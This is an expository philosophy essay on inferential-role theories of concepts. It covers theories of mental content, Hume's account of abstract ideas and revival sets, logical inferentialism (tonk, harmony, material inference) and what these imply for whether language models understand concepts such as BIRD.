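# Concepts as Inferential Roles, and What They Imply for Understanding in AI Systems

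## Concepts, their content and what it means to individuate them

A concept is a component of thought, such as BIRD or TRIANGLE, that lets a thinker classify things and reason about them as members of a kind. Someone who has the concept BIRD can class a wren with an ostrich, expect an unfamiliar bird to have hatched from an egg, and wonder whether the dodo could fly. (Philosophers capitalize the names of concepts to distinguish BIRD from the word "bird" and from the animals.) It is fairly uncontroversial that thoughts have such components, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) begins from the idea that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts. Philosophers disagree about what makes a component the concept of birds rather than of bats, or of nothing at all. According to one family of answers, called "inferential role" or "conceptual role" semantics, the difference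 lies in the inferences that the component supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's dictum that the meaning of a word is its use, and arguably as far back as Kant, but credits Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic theory built around inference. The idea also bears on a newer dispute about language models, which draw many of the right inferences about birds after learning mostly from text.

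### Carriers, content and reference

Suppose a woman looks out of the window and thinks that there is a bird on the fence. Something in her head carries the thought, perhaps a silently spoken word, an image of a small brown shape, or a pattern of firing neurons. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses the philosophers' term "vehicle" for anything that might do this. The content is what the vehicle represents, in this case that there is a bird on the fence. A whole thought can be true or false, but the concept BIRD is only part of one, so it is neither. Its content is birds, or the property of being a bird.

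Carriers and contents have different properties. The word "bird" has four letters, and a thought that snow is cold is not itself cold (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*). Different carriers can also have the same content ("bird", "oiseau", a sketch), so finding a carrier does not settle what its content is. Michael Dummett used this point against the view that a concept is something that comes before the mind. He argued that only an image or something similar can come to mind, and that we must still explain what it is for the thinker to associate it with the concept. Philosophers who accept this argument tend to say that a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The default view in cognitive science is still that concepts are mental representations, while others take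 them to be abstract meanings. An inferential-role theorist need not choose at the outset, since an ability to infer and a symbol used in inferences can both have an inferential role.

Reference is the thing, kind or property in the world that a word or concept picks out. It does not account for every difference between thoughts, though some theorists use "content" to mean reference alone. UNICORN and DRAGON both pick out nothing, yet a thought about unicorns differs from a thought about dragons. Thoughts can also differ when they refer to the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of table salt, which is sodium chloride. A person who knows both expressions may, without being irrational, accept that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. Similarly, the zoological class Aves contains all birds and nothing else, yet a child who is certain that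 birds lay eggs may have no opinion about whether members of Aves do.

A concept's content must also be able to differ from the thing a thinker applies it to. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories of content, a person glimpses crumpled paper blowing along the street and takes it for a cat. The person applies a CAT representation to the paper, which is its target on this occasion, but its content is still *cat*. If the content changed to match the target, the person would be thinking correctly about paper and would have made no mistake. Any account of BIRD has to allow for this kind of error, and the simplest accounts do not.

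### What individuating a concept requires

To individuate a concept is to say what makes two states instances of the same concept or of different ones. The two states may belong to one person at different times, to two people, or to a person and a machine.

Individuating concepts by the mental representations that carry them gives too many concepts. Christopher Peacocke objects to identifying concepts with mental representations because different people may represent the same concept differently. The usual reply is that two minds can each hold an instance of a single type of representation, much as two speakers can each utter the word "chair". That is reasonable, but it leaves open when two instances belong to the same type, which was the original question. Individuating concepts by reference gives too few, because it would treat BIRD and MEMBER OF AVES as the same concept.

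Peacocke's own test falls between the two. Concepts C and D are distinct if and only if swapping one for the other somewhere in a complete thought can change whether the thought is potentially informative. "Birds are birds" is uninformative, but "Birds are members of Aves" might be informative, so the concepts "birds" and "members of Aves" differ. The test is useful, but it shows only that two concepts differ, not what the difference consists in. It also applies only to contents that somebody has already identified, so it cannot by itself establish that what goes on in a stranger's head, or in a computer, is a thought about birds.

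Individuating a concept also differs from describing everything associated with it. A birdwatcher may connect birds with feathers and migration, and also with early mornings and cold feet. She could lose the last two connections and still think about birds. It is less clear whether she could lose the connection with feathers. A theory that individuates BIRD must either distinguish the connections that make it that concept from those that don't, or accept that they all do.

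### Four answers to what makes a state a concept of birds

The oldest account of content is resemblance, on which an image is of birds because it looks like them. But resemblance is symmetric, unlike representation. A robin resembles its portrait exactly as much as the portrait resembles the robin, but the robin does not represent the portrait. Dennis Stampe raises another difficulty with an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Resemblance is even less adequate for concepts of kinds. An image of a robin looks much more like a wooden robin than like a penguin, and nothing in the image determines which things belong to the kind. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher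 who often took ideas to be mental images, tried to solve this problem by appealing to habits attached to a word, which already moves away from resemblance. The idea survives in a subtler form in what Martínez describes as structural representations, such as the maps in the brain's hippocampus, where relations among the parts of the representation mirror relations among the things represented.

Stampe's twins suggest a second answer, that a state is about birds because birds reliably cause it, much as smoke indicates fire. This answer handles Judy and Trudy easily but has more difficulty with mistakes. Suppose that a bat at dusk triggers the state that birds usually trigger. If the content is whatever causes the state, then the content is *bird or bat*, and the thinker was right after all. Every would-be error becomes a truth, which philosophers call the disjunction problem, after the "or".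 One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. But even in good light the causal chain from a bird to a thought runs through a pattern on the retina, and the repair gives no reason to say that the thought is about the bird rather than the pattern. Jerry Fodor proposed instead that bats trigger BIRD only because birds do, while birds would trigger it whether or not bats did, and that this one-way dependence makes birds the content. No repair has won general agreement.

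Inferential-role theorists have a different objection to causal accounts, which is that responding reliably to something is not enough to have a concept of it. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but we do not credit it with the concept HEAT. On their view, grasping RED requires not only responding to red things but also knowing that they are coloured and not blue.

The third answer appeals to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the usual analysis, an item's function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that led to their selection. So if a state has the function of tracking birds and a bat triggers it, the state has malfunctioned, but its content is still *bird*. The main attraction of these teleological theories is that they allow for this kind of error. Many of their defenders hold that learning or conditioning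 can also confer functions, so evolution need not have selected for BIRD in particular. Training might likewise confer functions on the states of an artificial network, though that needs a separate argument. Critics reply that functions still leave content indeterminate, too coarse to match the fine distinctions that thinkers draw.

"Function" in this sense differs from functional role, though the two are easy to confuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, a damaged pineal gland keeps its function of secreting melatonin even when it can no longer do so. A functional role, by contrast, is usually a pattern of causes and effects that a state is disposed to have, so a state that has lost the disposition has, to that extent, lost the role. A theorist who relies on dispositions alone therefore needs some other way to say that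 a thinker has made a bad inference with a concept rather than acquired a new one.

The fourth answer is that a state is a concept of birds because of the part it plays in inference. The standard example is VIXEN. Having this concept means being prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". Similarly, someone with the concept BIRD would infer "it is a bird" from "it is a robin", then infer "it is an animal" and reject "it is a fish". This answer can distinguish the concepts of table salt and sodium chloride, since the two expressions support different inferences for anyone who has not learned the chemistry. It also excludes the thermostat, which makes no such inferences. However, inferential roles need careful definition, people who disagree about birds draw different inferences about them, and the answer does not yet explain how the concept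 is connected to actual birds.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists role in reasoning, causal relations and biological function as the main proposals about mental content, and leaves out resemblance. The three are not strict rivals, since some philosophers hold a two-factor theory, in which one part of content depends on inferential role inside the thinker and another on a relation to the world.

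### Content of any kind, this content, and understanding

People tend to conflate three questions about a state: whether it has any content, which content it has if so, and whether the system that has the state understands anything.

The rings in a tree stump show why we need to ask whether a state represents anything at all. A forester can tell the tree's age from the rings because the two correlate, but Martínez points out that nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, or whether memorisation and a kind of table look-up drive all of it. Yetman treats this question as a foundation for the harder disputes about concepts and understanding. That order seems right, since it would be odd to argue over whether a state means *bird*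 or *feathered thing* without first having reason to think that it means anything.

The third question is also separate, as a field guide shows. The guide has quite specific content about birds, yet it understands nothing. Its content is arguably borrowed, because readers and writers have conventions for its words, as they do for "%". Most theories of mental content aim at content that is not borrowed, but even these do not usually try to explain how anyone grasps or understands a meaning. The earlier version of the teleological entry makes this explicit. A causal theorist can consistently say that a simple creature has a state about flies and understands nothing about them.

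Inferential-role theorists find it harder to keep the second and third questions apart. They hold that understanding "brother" is being prepared to make certain inferences with it, and that those same inferences give the word its meaning. A system that made them all would have the content and, it seems, the understanding. Much of the argument over AI is about whether this is a strength of the view or a sign that it makes understanding too easy to achieve.

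The kind of understanding at issue is modest, however. A four-year-old understands BIRD without understanding why birds' bones are light. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes these kinds of understanding in a hierarchy that runs from concepts through facts to principles. At the lowest level, a system has a single internal representation that unites different descriptions and appearances of one thing, so that "robin redbreast" and "the little bird on the Christmas card" both activate it. A system might have such a representation without understanding the principles of the subject. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that in language models the higher kinds of understanding, where they exist, operate alongside cruder rules of thumb rather than replacing them.

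In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Lin credits current models with a good deal of functional understanding but no experiential understanding. This division would be disputed by defenders of "phenomenal intentionality", who hold that mental states represent what they do because of what it is like to have them. If they are right, a system without experience has no content of its own and so cannot understand BIRD. According to inferential role, causal and teleological theories, by contrast, mental states do not get their content from what it is like to have them.

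### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the current numbers, computes a contribution and adds it to them. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, layer ℓ performs the step

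h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1)),

where h(ℓ) stands for the activations, the list of numbers after that layer, and F for the layer's own computation. After the last layer the network converts the activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "A robin is a kind of", a good model puts a high probability on "bird". A separate rule picks a token on the basis of these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the whole procedure runs again. Many current models also take in images.

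Each layer's computation depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a corpus that may contain trillions of tokens, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that came next. The model's only source for the fact that robins are birds is what people have written.

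The result continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Developers next train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on people's preferences between answers, and, for subjects such as mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of whether its answers are correct. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over them. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that carries out the actions it writes, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to its text for the next step.

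A language model therefore offers two obvious candidates for a carrier of BIRD, the token "bird" and something in the activations. The second is unlikely to be a single artificial neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. Researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each respond to one recognisable thing or property. Even a direction that responds to wrens, penguins and the word "oiseau" might have no effect on the model's output, since a model need not use all the information that an observer can read out of it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations along that direction and see whether the model's output about birds changes too.

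## How Hume makes a particular idea stand for a whole kind

David Hume held that people think mostly in mental images, which are a poor fit for concepts of kinds. A pictured triangle has particular angles, yet people reason about triangles in general and usually get it right. In *Of abstract ideas*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that the image remains particular and that its generality comes from a habit attached to the word "triangle", which brings other triangles to mind when they are needed for the reasoning. This looks much like an inferential-role theory, but Hume also relied on resemblance, and his interpreters disagree about whether habit or resemblance determines what an idea is about.

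### Locke, Berkeley and the general triangle

John Locke, whose *Essay concerning Human Understanding* Hume was answering, held that general words stand for general ideas. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Locke thought we acquire these by starting with the idea of a particular horse, such as Bucephalus, and removing whatever distinguishes it from other horses, which leaves a partial idea that fits them all. Removing more gives the idea of an animal. Locke believed we could not do without such ideas. Collier (2005), in *Hume and cognitive science*, finds three tasks for them in the *Essay*. They give general words a meaning, they let a geometer prove something about every triangle at once, and they serve as a standard for sorting, as when someone checks a yellow metal against the idea of gold.

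Locke also wrote that the general idea of a triangle is "neither equilateral, equicrural, nor scalene, but all and none of these at once". (An equicrural, or isosceles, triangle has two equal sides, and a scalene one has none.) Mattey finds it unclear why Locke said this, since a partial idea needs to contain only what triangles have in common. George Berkeley asked his readers to look for such an idea in their own minds, and was confident they would not find one. He rejected partial ideas as well, because any man he could imagine was tall, short or middle-sized and had skin of some colour. He proposed that a particular idea becomes general when we make it stand for all other ideas of the same sort. Hume thought this one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years. His own contribution was to explain it by custom, or habit.

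Hume argued that a finite mind can represent men of every size at once, imperfectly but well enough for thought and conversation. He was responding to a dilemma: the idea of a man applies to men of every size, so it must represent either all sizes at once or no particular size. Other philosophers had chosen the second option because they thought the first would take a mind of infinite capacity. Hume rejected the second because he held that an idea with no particular size is impossible.

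Hume gave three arguments against indeterminate ideas. First, the mind can separate only things that differ, and the precise length of a line is no different from the line itself, so nobody can think of the line without that length. Second, he held that the mind contains impressions, which include sensations, and ideas, which are copies of impressions and differ from them only in being fainter. Every impression of a line has a definite length, so every idea of a line does too. Third, a triangle with no definite proportions could not exist, and whatever we can clearly conceive could exist, so we cannot conceive of such a triangle.

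Collier thinks a defender of Locke can resist all three arguments. The argument from separation has force only if ideas are images, and some philosophers doubt it even then, since an image may be sketchy. (Weintraub (2022), in *A Neglected Aspect of Hume's Nominalism*, holds instead that only the copying argument for nominalism depends on imagery. By "nominalism" she means the view that every idea is definite in all the respects it represents.) Locke also denied that abstract ideas are copies, because he thought the mind builds them out of copies. Against the argument from possibility, the defender can say that an idea may leave out a triangle's proportions without being an idea of a triangle that has none. The sentence "there is a triangle on the blackboard" leaves them out in the same way. This reply seems right to the extent that ideas can be more like sentences than like pictures.

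Hume placed his "chief confidence" in these arguments, but his explanation of how people think about kinds does not depend on them. Even if abstract ideas are possible, people may still think about kinds using particular ideas and habits.

### From a resemblance to a habit

A person first notices a resemblance among objects they often encounter, such as a sail, a gable and a slice of toast cut corner to corner, and applies one name to them all despite their differences. With repetition this becomes a custom. Later, hearing the word "triangle" revives both the idea of one triangle, with its own size and angles, and the custom. The other triangles do not come to mind. Hume wrote that they are present "only in power", meaning that the thinker is ready to recall any of them if a purpose requires it. Don Garrett, a historian of philosophy, introduced the term "revival set" for the ideas that a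 general term disposes the mind to recall, and other commentators have adopted it.

Hume's example shows what this readiness is for. Suppose the word "triangle" makes someone picture an equilateral triangle. She might assert that the three angles of a triangle are equal, which is true of the figure she has in mind. The scalene and isosceles triangles she had overlooked then "immediately crowd in upon us", as Hume puts it, and she sees that the claim is false. A triangle with angles of 30, 60 and 90 degrees is enough to refute it. John Tienson called the revival set a "counterexample machine", as Collier reports. The name fits because the recalled triangles prevent a bad inference from one image to the whole kind.

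It is less clear why the mind recalls the triangles that expose the error. The custom covers everything the word applies to, including countless other equilateral triangles, and recalling those would not reveal the mistake. Hume offered analogies, such as that a person can reason about the number one thousand without an adequate idea of it, and that the opening word of a poem can bring back verses the person could not recall. He added that the resemblance among the ideas makes them easier to recall, but he ultimately attributed their timely recall to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". He also admitted that the recall sometimes fails, chiefly with complicated ideas, and that false reasoning often results.

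The revival set must also include instances the thinker has never encountered. Weintraub imagines a person who has seen only houses with an even number of windows. If his revival set held only those houses, nothing in it could correct the belief that all houses have an even number, yet people easily avoid such mistakes. So the imagination must be able to supply houses he has never seen. Even then, the instances can only refute a general claim, not prove it. Iizuka (2019), in *Hume’s Theory of Abstraction*, points out that finding that the angles of any number of triangles add up to 180 degrees does not show that they always do. Collier credits Hume with explaining geometrical proof without abstract ideas, but this seems too generous, since failing to think of a counterexample is not a proof.

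Psychologists have tested a modern version of Hume's view. In an experiment that Collier describes, Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968) trained people to sort patterns of random dots into two classes, each made by distorting a prototype that people did not see during training. People later classified the prototypes as efficiently as the patterns they had practised on, and Posner and Keele concluded that they had formed an abstract representation of each class. A decade later Medin and Schaffer replied that a mind storing only particular instances would do the same, because the prototype closely resembles more of the stored patterns than any other pattern does. Collier regards the result as a stalemate between Lockean and Humean theories. However, the experiments tested only how people sort patterns, and not whether they recall counterexamples when they generalize, which is the more distinctive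 part of Hume's account.

### One image, five terms

Hume next observed that a single image can serve several words. The idea of an equilateral triangle one inch high can stand for "figure", "rectilineal figure" (one with straight sides), "regular figure" (one whose sides and angles are all equal), "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". He thought we would not confuse these words, because each triggers its own habit.

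To make Hume's claim more exact, suppose that someone with this image in mind makes three true assertions about it: its sides are straight, it has three sides, and its angles are equal. For each word, the table gives a counterexample that the habit could bring to mind if she meant an assertion to apply to everything the word covers.

| Word | "Its sides are straight" | "It has three sides" | "Its angles are equal" |
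|---|---|---|---|
| figure | a circle | a square | a scalene triangle |
| rectilineal figure | none | a square | a scalene triangle |
| regular figure | none | a square | none |
| triangle | none | none | a scalene triangle |
| equilateral triangle | none | none | none |

No two rows are the same, so three assertions are enough to tell the five thoughts apart, although the picture never changes. The words also differ, but a difference in sound would not by itself make a difference in content, since "bird" and "oiseau" mean the same thing. The thoughts differ in which conclusions the thinker is ready to reject. *Hume’s (Berkeleyan) Language of Representation* (Hamid, 2015) makes a similar point about an idea copied from one strawberry, which represents that strawberry but could also serve as the abstract idea of redness.

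Hume also described a case that does not require a complete image. When people talk of government, negotiation or conquest, he said, they seldom spread out in their minds all the simple ideas that make up these complex ones, yet they can still avoid talking nonsense. If someone says that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest, instead of negotiation, everyone notices the absurdity at once. Hume explained this by a custom of "attributing certain relations to ideas", which "still follows the words". He did not mention anyone recalling a particular war in which the weaker side failed to conquer. Iizuka suggests, following Yorozuya's book *Hume on Causation* (2018), that the recalled scalene triangle may likewise play only a supporting part in the triangle case. If so, the speaker rejects the claim about equal angles mainly because she has learned how people use "triangle".

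### The marble globe and the trouble with resemblance

Hume used the same principles to explain how we distinguish qualities that we cannot picture apart. A globe of white marble gives us a single impression of white colour in a round shape, and he thought nobody could picture the shape without some colour. But when we compare it with a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, we find that it resembles the first in shape and the second in colour. On his account, we think about the white globe's shape by picturing the globe, colour included, while attending to its resemblance to the black globe, and we think about its colour by attending to its resemblance to the white cube instead. Philosophers of the time called this a distinction of reason.

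Hume's account now depends heavily on resemblance, and critics have long suspected that this reintroduces general ideas. Baxter (2011), in *Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance*, reviews several versions of the charge. Norman Kemp Smith argued that recognizing a resemblance already requires a general idea, so seeing that two globes are alike in shape would take a general idea of that shape. Edmund Husserl argued that the account leads to a regress. If we tell colour from shape by telling one resemblance from another, we need some way to distinguish the resemblances. Hume's method would have us compare them with further resemblances, which we would then have to distinguish in turn.

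The main support for Hume against Kemp Smith comes from a note Hume added in an appendix. He wrote that blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet, although all three are simple ideas and so have no part in common. Things can therefore resemble each other without sharing an element for an abstract idea to represent. Iizuka extends the point to ordinary objects. The reds of apples range from crimson to a yellowish red, and these shades are merely alike, even though we might say that the apples have redness in common.

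A defender can also deny that the thinker must recognize a resemblance for it to have an effect. The likeness between two apples could cause one to bring the other to mind even if the thinker has no idea of likeness. This reply seems to stop the regress for revival sets, although Hume's remark that we have "found a resemblance" suggests something more deliberate. It helps less with the marble globe, where the thinker has to attend to one resemblance and ignore another.

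The reply also doesn't settle which resemblance a word picks up. A strawberry resembles a fire engine in colour and a pear in being a fruit. Hamid calls this a bootstrapping problem, because Hume has to separate relevant from irrelevant similarities without an abstract idea to mark the relevant ones. Other people's usage narrows the choice. A child who hears "red" applied to strawberries and fire engines but not to pears has fewer resemblances to go on, for much the same reason that the black globe and the white cube help with the white globe. But any run of examples is finite and can be continued in more than one way. Iizuka imagines a speaker who connects "triangle" only with equilateral triangles of various sizes. Nothing in that speaker's revival set would correct the belief that the angles of a triangle are equal, so if he is mistaken, the standard he violates must come from somewhere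 else. Iizuka looks for it in the practice of a language.

Baxter's own objection is that Hume's claims about resemblance contradict each other. Hume held that the respects in which a simple thing resembles other things are not distinct from the thing itself, so the white globe's shape is the globe, and so is its colour. But the white globe resembles the black globe in shape and differs from it in colour. If its shape and colour are the same thing, the white globe both resembles and does not resemble the black one in the same respect. Baxter does not recommend giving up any of these claims, since each seems true, but suspects that reconciling them may require new conceptual resources.

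### Can anyone think of brown Fido as black?

Hume explained general terms at length but said almost nothing about how proper names work. Weintraub first considers the simplest account, on which "Fido" stands for a single idea of Fido. That idea must have definite qualities, including a colour, say brown. On Garrett's account of Humean judgement, to believe that Fido is brown is to have a lively idea of Fido that belongs to the revival set of "brown", and merely to conceive of this is to have a faint idea of him in that set. To think of Fido as black, someone would need her idea of Fido to belong to the revival set of "black", but it is an idea of a brown dog. She could picture a dog just like him with a black coat, but by hypothesis that would not be her idea of Fido. So she could think of Fido only as having the colour she believes he has, but people are plainly not limited in this way.

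The single idea causes a second problem. Someone could tell that Fido's coat is closer to brown than that of Spot, a black dog, just by comparing her ideas of the two. Hume treated truths that depend only on ideas, such as those of geometry, as knowable without experience, so this truth about Fido's coat would be too, but nobody can learn a dog's colour without experience.

Garrett has suggested that names have revival sets too. The set for a monument would include views from the front and the back, and the set for a person would include ideas of her as a child and as an adult. Weintraub replies that these are all views of how the thing actually is. If Fido is brown all his life, no view of him will show a black coat. She proposes that the set should contain ideas of ways Fido could be, including some in which his coat is black. Nobody has seen Fido with a black coat, so the imagination would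 have to construct those ideas, but it already has to do the same for unseen houses.

This solves both problems, though Weintraub does not endorse it and offers it only as an extension that Hume could accept. It raises the question of what makes the picture of a black dog a picture of Fido when it would match some other black dog better. Resemblance cannot explain this, and the picture's origin in experience cannot either, at least not simply, because the imagination has taken the shape from one animal and perhaps the colour from another. The picture seems to count as one of Fido because the name "Fido" disposes the thinker to recall it and use it in thoughts about him. The repair therefore makes an idea's content depend more on its role than Hume's original account did, and it still does not explain what connects the name to the dog.

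### How far this is a role theory

Garrett (2006) takes this side of Hume furthest, arguing in *Hume's naturalistic theory of representation* that for Hume no idea represents anything just by its own nature. An idea represents a thing by playing a significant part of that thing's causal or functional role, through the mental effects and dispositions it produces. So one idea can represent a particular and another a kind, even if the two are exactly alike as images. Hume gives this reading some support in the *Treatise*, where he writes that an idea bears no mark in itself of its reference to an object.

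In a later book, Garrett also attributed an "inferential role" and a "conceptual role" to Humean concepts, based on the passage about conquest and negotiation. Millican (2014), in *Skepticism about Garrett's Hume*, objects that this goes well beyond what the passage implies. He notes that Garrett's paragraph refers to nine sections of Garrett's own book and only once to Hume's text, and that after the *Treatise* Hume explicitly mentioned his theory of abstract ideas only in a footnote. Millican seems right, since it is hard to find an inferential-role theory in Hume's own writing, although someone could build one from his materials.

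Another worry, which Iizuka reports from Sonia Sedivy, is that any such theory would be circular, because an image must already be general to play the inferential role that is supposed to make it general. A scalene triangle conflicts with the claim about equal angles only if the claim concerns all triangles, not just the figure in the thinker's mind. Iizuka answers that Hume was describing how people come to use particular images in a general way, not what makes the resulting inferences appropriate. The practice of a language supplies that standard, so Hume need not get it from the image. This answer removes the circularity but leaves an important part of the explanation outside Hume's theory, as well as the question of whether such a custom is inference at all.

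Hamid gives a different reason to doubt that Hume was entirely a role theorist. Hume argued that we have no idea of a power in objects, because ideas are copies of impressions and no impression contains any power. If an idea could represent power without copying it, as a key can stand for property, the argument would fail. Hume reasoned the same way against several ideas he thought empty, including that of an immaterial soul, so he could hardly have given up copying as a source of content.

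Jerry Fodor took nearly the opposite lesson from the *Treatise*. As Tim Crane explains in a review of Fodor's *Hume Variations* (2003), Fodor rejected Hume's empiricism but admired his theory of ideas, on which thinking involves mental particulars that are either simple or built from simple ones. Fodor used this theory against philosophers who explain concepts by abilities to sort or infer, arguing that a thinker must be able to think about triangles before she can infer anything about them. Demeter (2021), in *Fodor’s guide to the Humean mind*, thinks that Fodor's Hume is too simple in one respect. Fodor treated association as a causal law governing which idea follows which, but Hume also used it to explain how the colour, taste and smell of an apple unite in one complex idea without following one another.

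Fodor's reading fits the particular image well enough. It fits the five terms less well, because there one image accompanies five thoughts, unless the words themselves count as the mental particulars that differ. One of Fodor's examples also exposes a weakness in the revival set. Every triangle is a trilateral, a figure with three sides, and every trilateral is a triangle. Sorting triangles from squares produces the same piles as sorting trilaterals from squares, so the piles do not show which concept the sorter used. The revival sets of "triangle" and "trilateral" would likewise contain the same figures and supply the same counterexamples. Hume's five terms avoid this problem only because each covers a different range of things. Crane adds that causal theories of content, including the kind Fodor favoured, face the same problem, and that Fodor dealt with it by appealing to distinct mental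 representations of the same thing.

On Karl Schafer's reading, which Hamid summarizes, copying explains why an image is of a one-inch equilateral triangle, and the image's role explains how it relates to other ideas, including the rest of its revival set. This reading fits Hume's text better than Garrett's or Fodor's. It makes Hume a role theorist about generality but not about the content of each particular idea. Even generality depends partly on resemblance, which determines which ideas the habit collects. Hume comes closest to doing without resemblance in the case of the weaker side and its supposed conquests, where a habit of relating the words is enough for us to notice the mistake.

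## How an inferential role is defined

"And" is the easiest word to define by its role in inference. Its introduction rule allows someone who accepts A and accepts B to accept "A and B". Its elimination rule allows someone who accepts "A and B" to accept A and to accept B. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, use the term "logical inferentialism" for the view that such rules determine the whole meaning of a logical word, and that to understand the word is to use it according to those rules.

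The rules for "and" seem to give its whole meaning. If they never lead from truths to a falsehood, the introduction rule guarantees that "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true, and the elimination rule guarantees that A and B are both true whenever "A and B" is. So "A and B" is true exactly when A is true and B is true, which is the meaning logic textbooks give it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian adds that it is hard to see what else could give "and" its meaning, since causal and teleological accounts don't apply to it. The same definition works for mental symbols. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, David Chalmers says that a mental symbol AND picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q together lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting each of them.

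"And" is a good first example but not a typical one, even among logical words. Rudolf Carnap noticed in the 1940s that the usual rules for "or" and "not" do not determine when sentences containing them are true. Suppose we count as true only what logic alone can prove. The rules still never lead from a true sentence to an untrue one, yet "It is raining or it is not raining" comes out true although neither half does.

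### Tonk and the demand for harmony

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show what goes wrong if any rules at all can give a word its meaning. Its introduction rule allows a step from A to "A tonk B", and its elimination rule allows a step from "A tonk B" to B. Someone who accepts that grass is green may therefore conclude "Grass is green tonk pigs fly", and from that, that pigs fly. Romero Rodríguez notes that tonk makes every sentence provable when the consequence relation is transitive, meaning that whatever follows from A's consequences also follows from A, but that the rules could be compatible with other kinds of consequence relation. Ordinary reasoning routinely chains steps as this example does, so tonk's rules remain a problem for it.

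Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can define a word only if adding them to a language is conservative. This means that the new rules must not let anyone prove a sentence that lacks the new word and was not provable before. Tonk fails this test because its rules let anyone prove "Pigs fly", which does not contain "tonk".

An older view is that the fault lies in the relation between the two rules. Gerhard Gentzen, who devised this style of rule in the 1930s, thought of a word's introduction rule as a kind of definition and its elimination rule as a consequence of that definition. Dummett called the required fit between them "harmony". One test for harmony is whether a proof that introduces a word and immediately eliminates it can do without that detour. If someone proves A, proves B, combines them into "A and B" and then infers A, the detour is unnecessary because she had already proved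 A. Logicians call removing such a detour a reduction. Tonk allows no reduction, because someone who goes from A through "A tonk B" to B may have had no other proof of B.

Reduction shows that the elimination rule is not too strong, but the rule could still be too weak. Suppose a word has the introduction rule for "and", but its elimination rule lets us infer only the left half. Every detour through this word can be removed, yet we can't infer the right half. Murzi and Steinberger therefore also require expansion, which means that the elimination rules must let us infer enough to rebuild the original sentence. From "A and B" we can infer A, infer B and recombine them. With the weaker word we could infer only A, which isn't enough to rebuild the sentence.

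Requiring harmony rules out tonk, but it may also rule out too much. In classical logic, "it is not the case that it is not raining" implies that it is raining. This rule does not fit the standard introduction rule for "not", which lets us conclude "not A" once A has led to a contradiction. Dummett and others took this as a reason to give up the classical rule. Their opponents showed that classical negation becomes harmonious if the rules cover denying sentences as well as asserting them. So whether a concept passes the test depends partly on how logicians write its rules.

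Conservativeness is also a doubtful test outside logic. A scientist who introduces a new concept usually hopes to use it to predict things, in the old vocabulary, that she could not predict before. Tonk still supports a weaker conclusion outside logic, that writing down a list of permitted inferences is not enough to define a concept.

### Inferences that depend on their subject

Most inferences with BIRD do not depend on logical words. In a 1953 paper, Sellars considered the inference from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet". He called this a material inference, and thought that the rules that license such inferences partly give words like "rain" and "wet" their meaning. A logician may instead treat the inference as shorthand for an argument with an unstated premise, that the streets get wet whenever it rains. The full argument is good because of its form, and would remain so if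 we replaced "rain" and "wet" with other words throughout. Sellars objected that people also accept, on a dry day, that if it were raining, the streets would be wet. A premise that only records what has always happened does not support that claim. On his view, the claim expresses a rule for inferring one thing from the other.

The proposal is more convincing for some inferences than for others. The inference from "it is a robin" to "it is a bird" holds in almost any circumstances we can describe. But rain would not wet streets that were under a roof, and it is odd to suppose that building a roof changes the meaning of "rain". Murzi and Steinberger mention Sellars's restriction to inferences that hold across a range of imagined circumstances. This helps to exclude accidental truths, such as that all the birds in this garden are robins, but it does not obviously separate the meaning of "rain"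 from very reliable knowledge about rain.

Material inference also changes the form a definition takes. The rules for "and" can define it on their own, and on some versions of logical inferentialism a person could understand "and" without understanding "not". But the rule that takes us from "robin" to "bird" helps define both words equally. The most persuasive examples come from physics. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), Ned Block recalls that his first physics course introduced "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. Rather than definitions in words he already knew, he learned how the new terms relate to one another, a few of their connections to older words, and above all how to get the right numbers when answering problems.

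Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate the point with the equation f = m·a, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related but does not exactly define any of them. Most people can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

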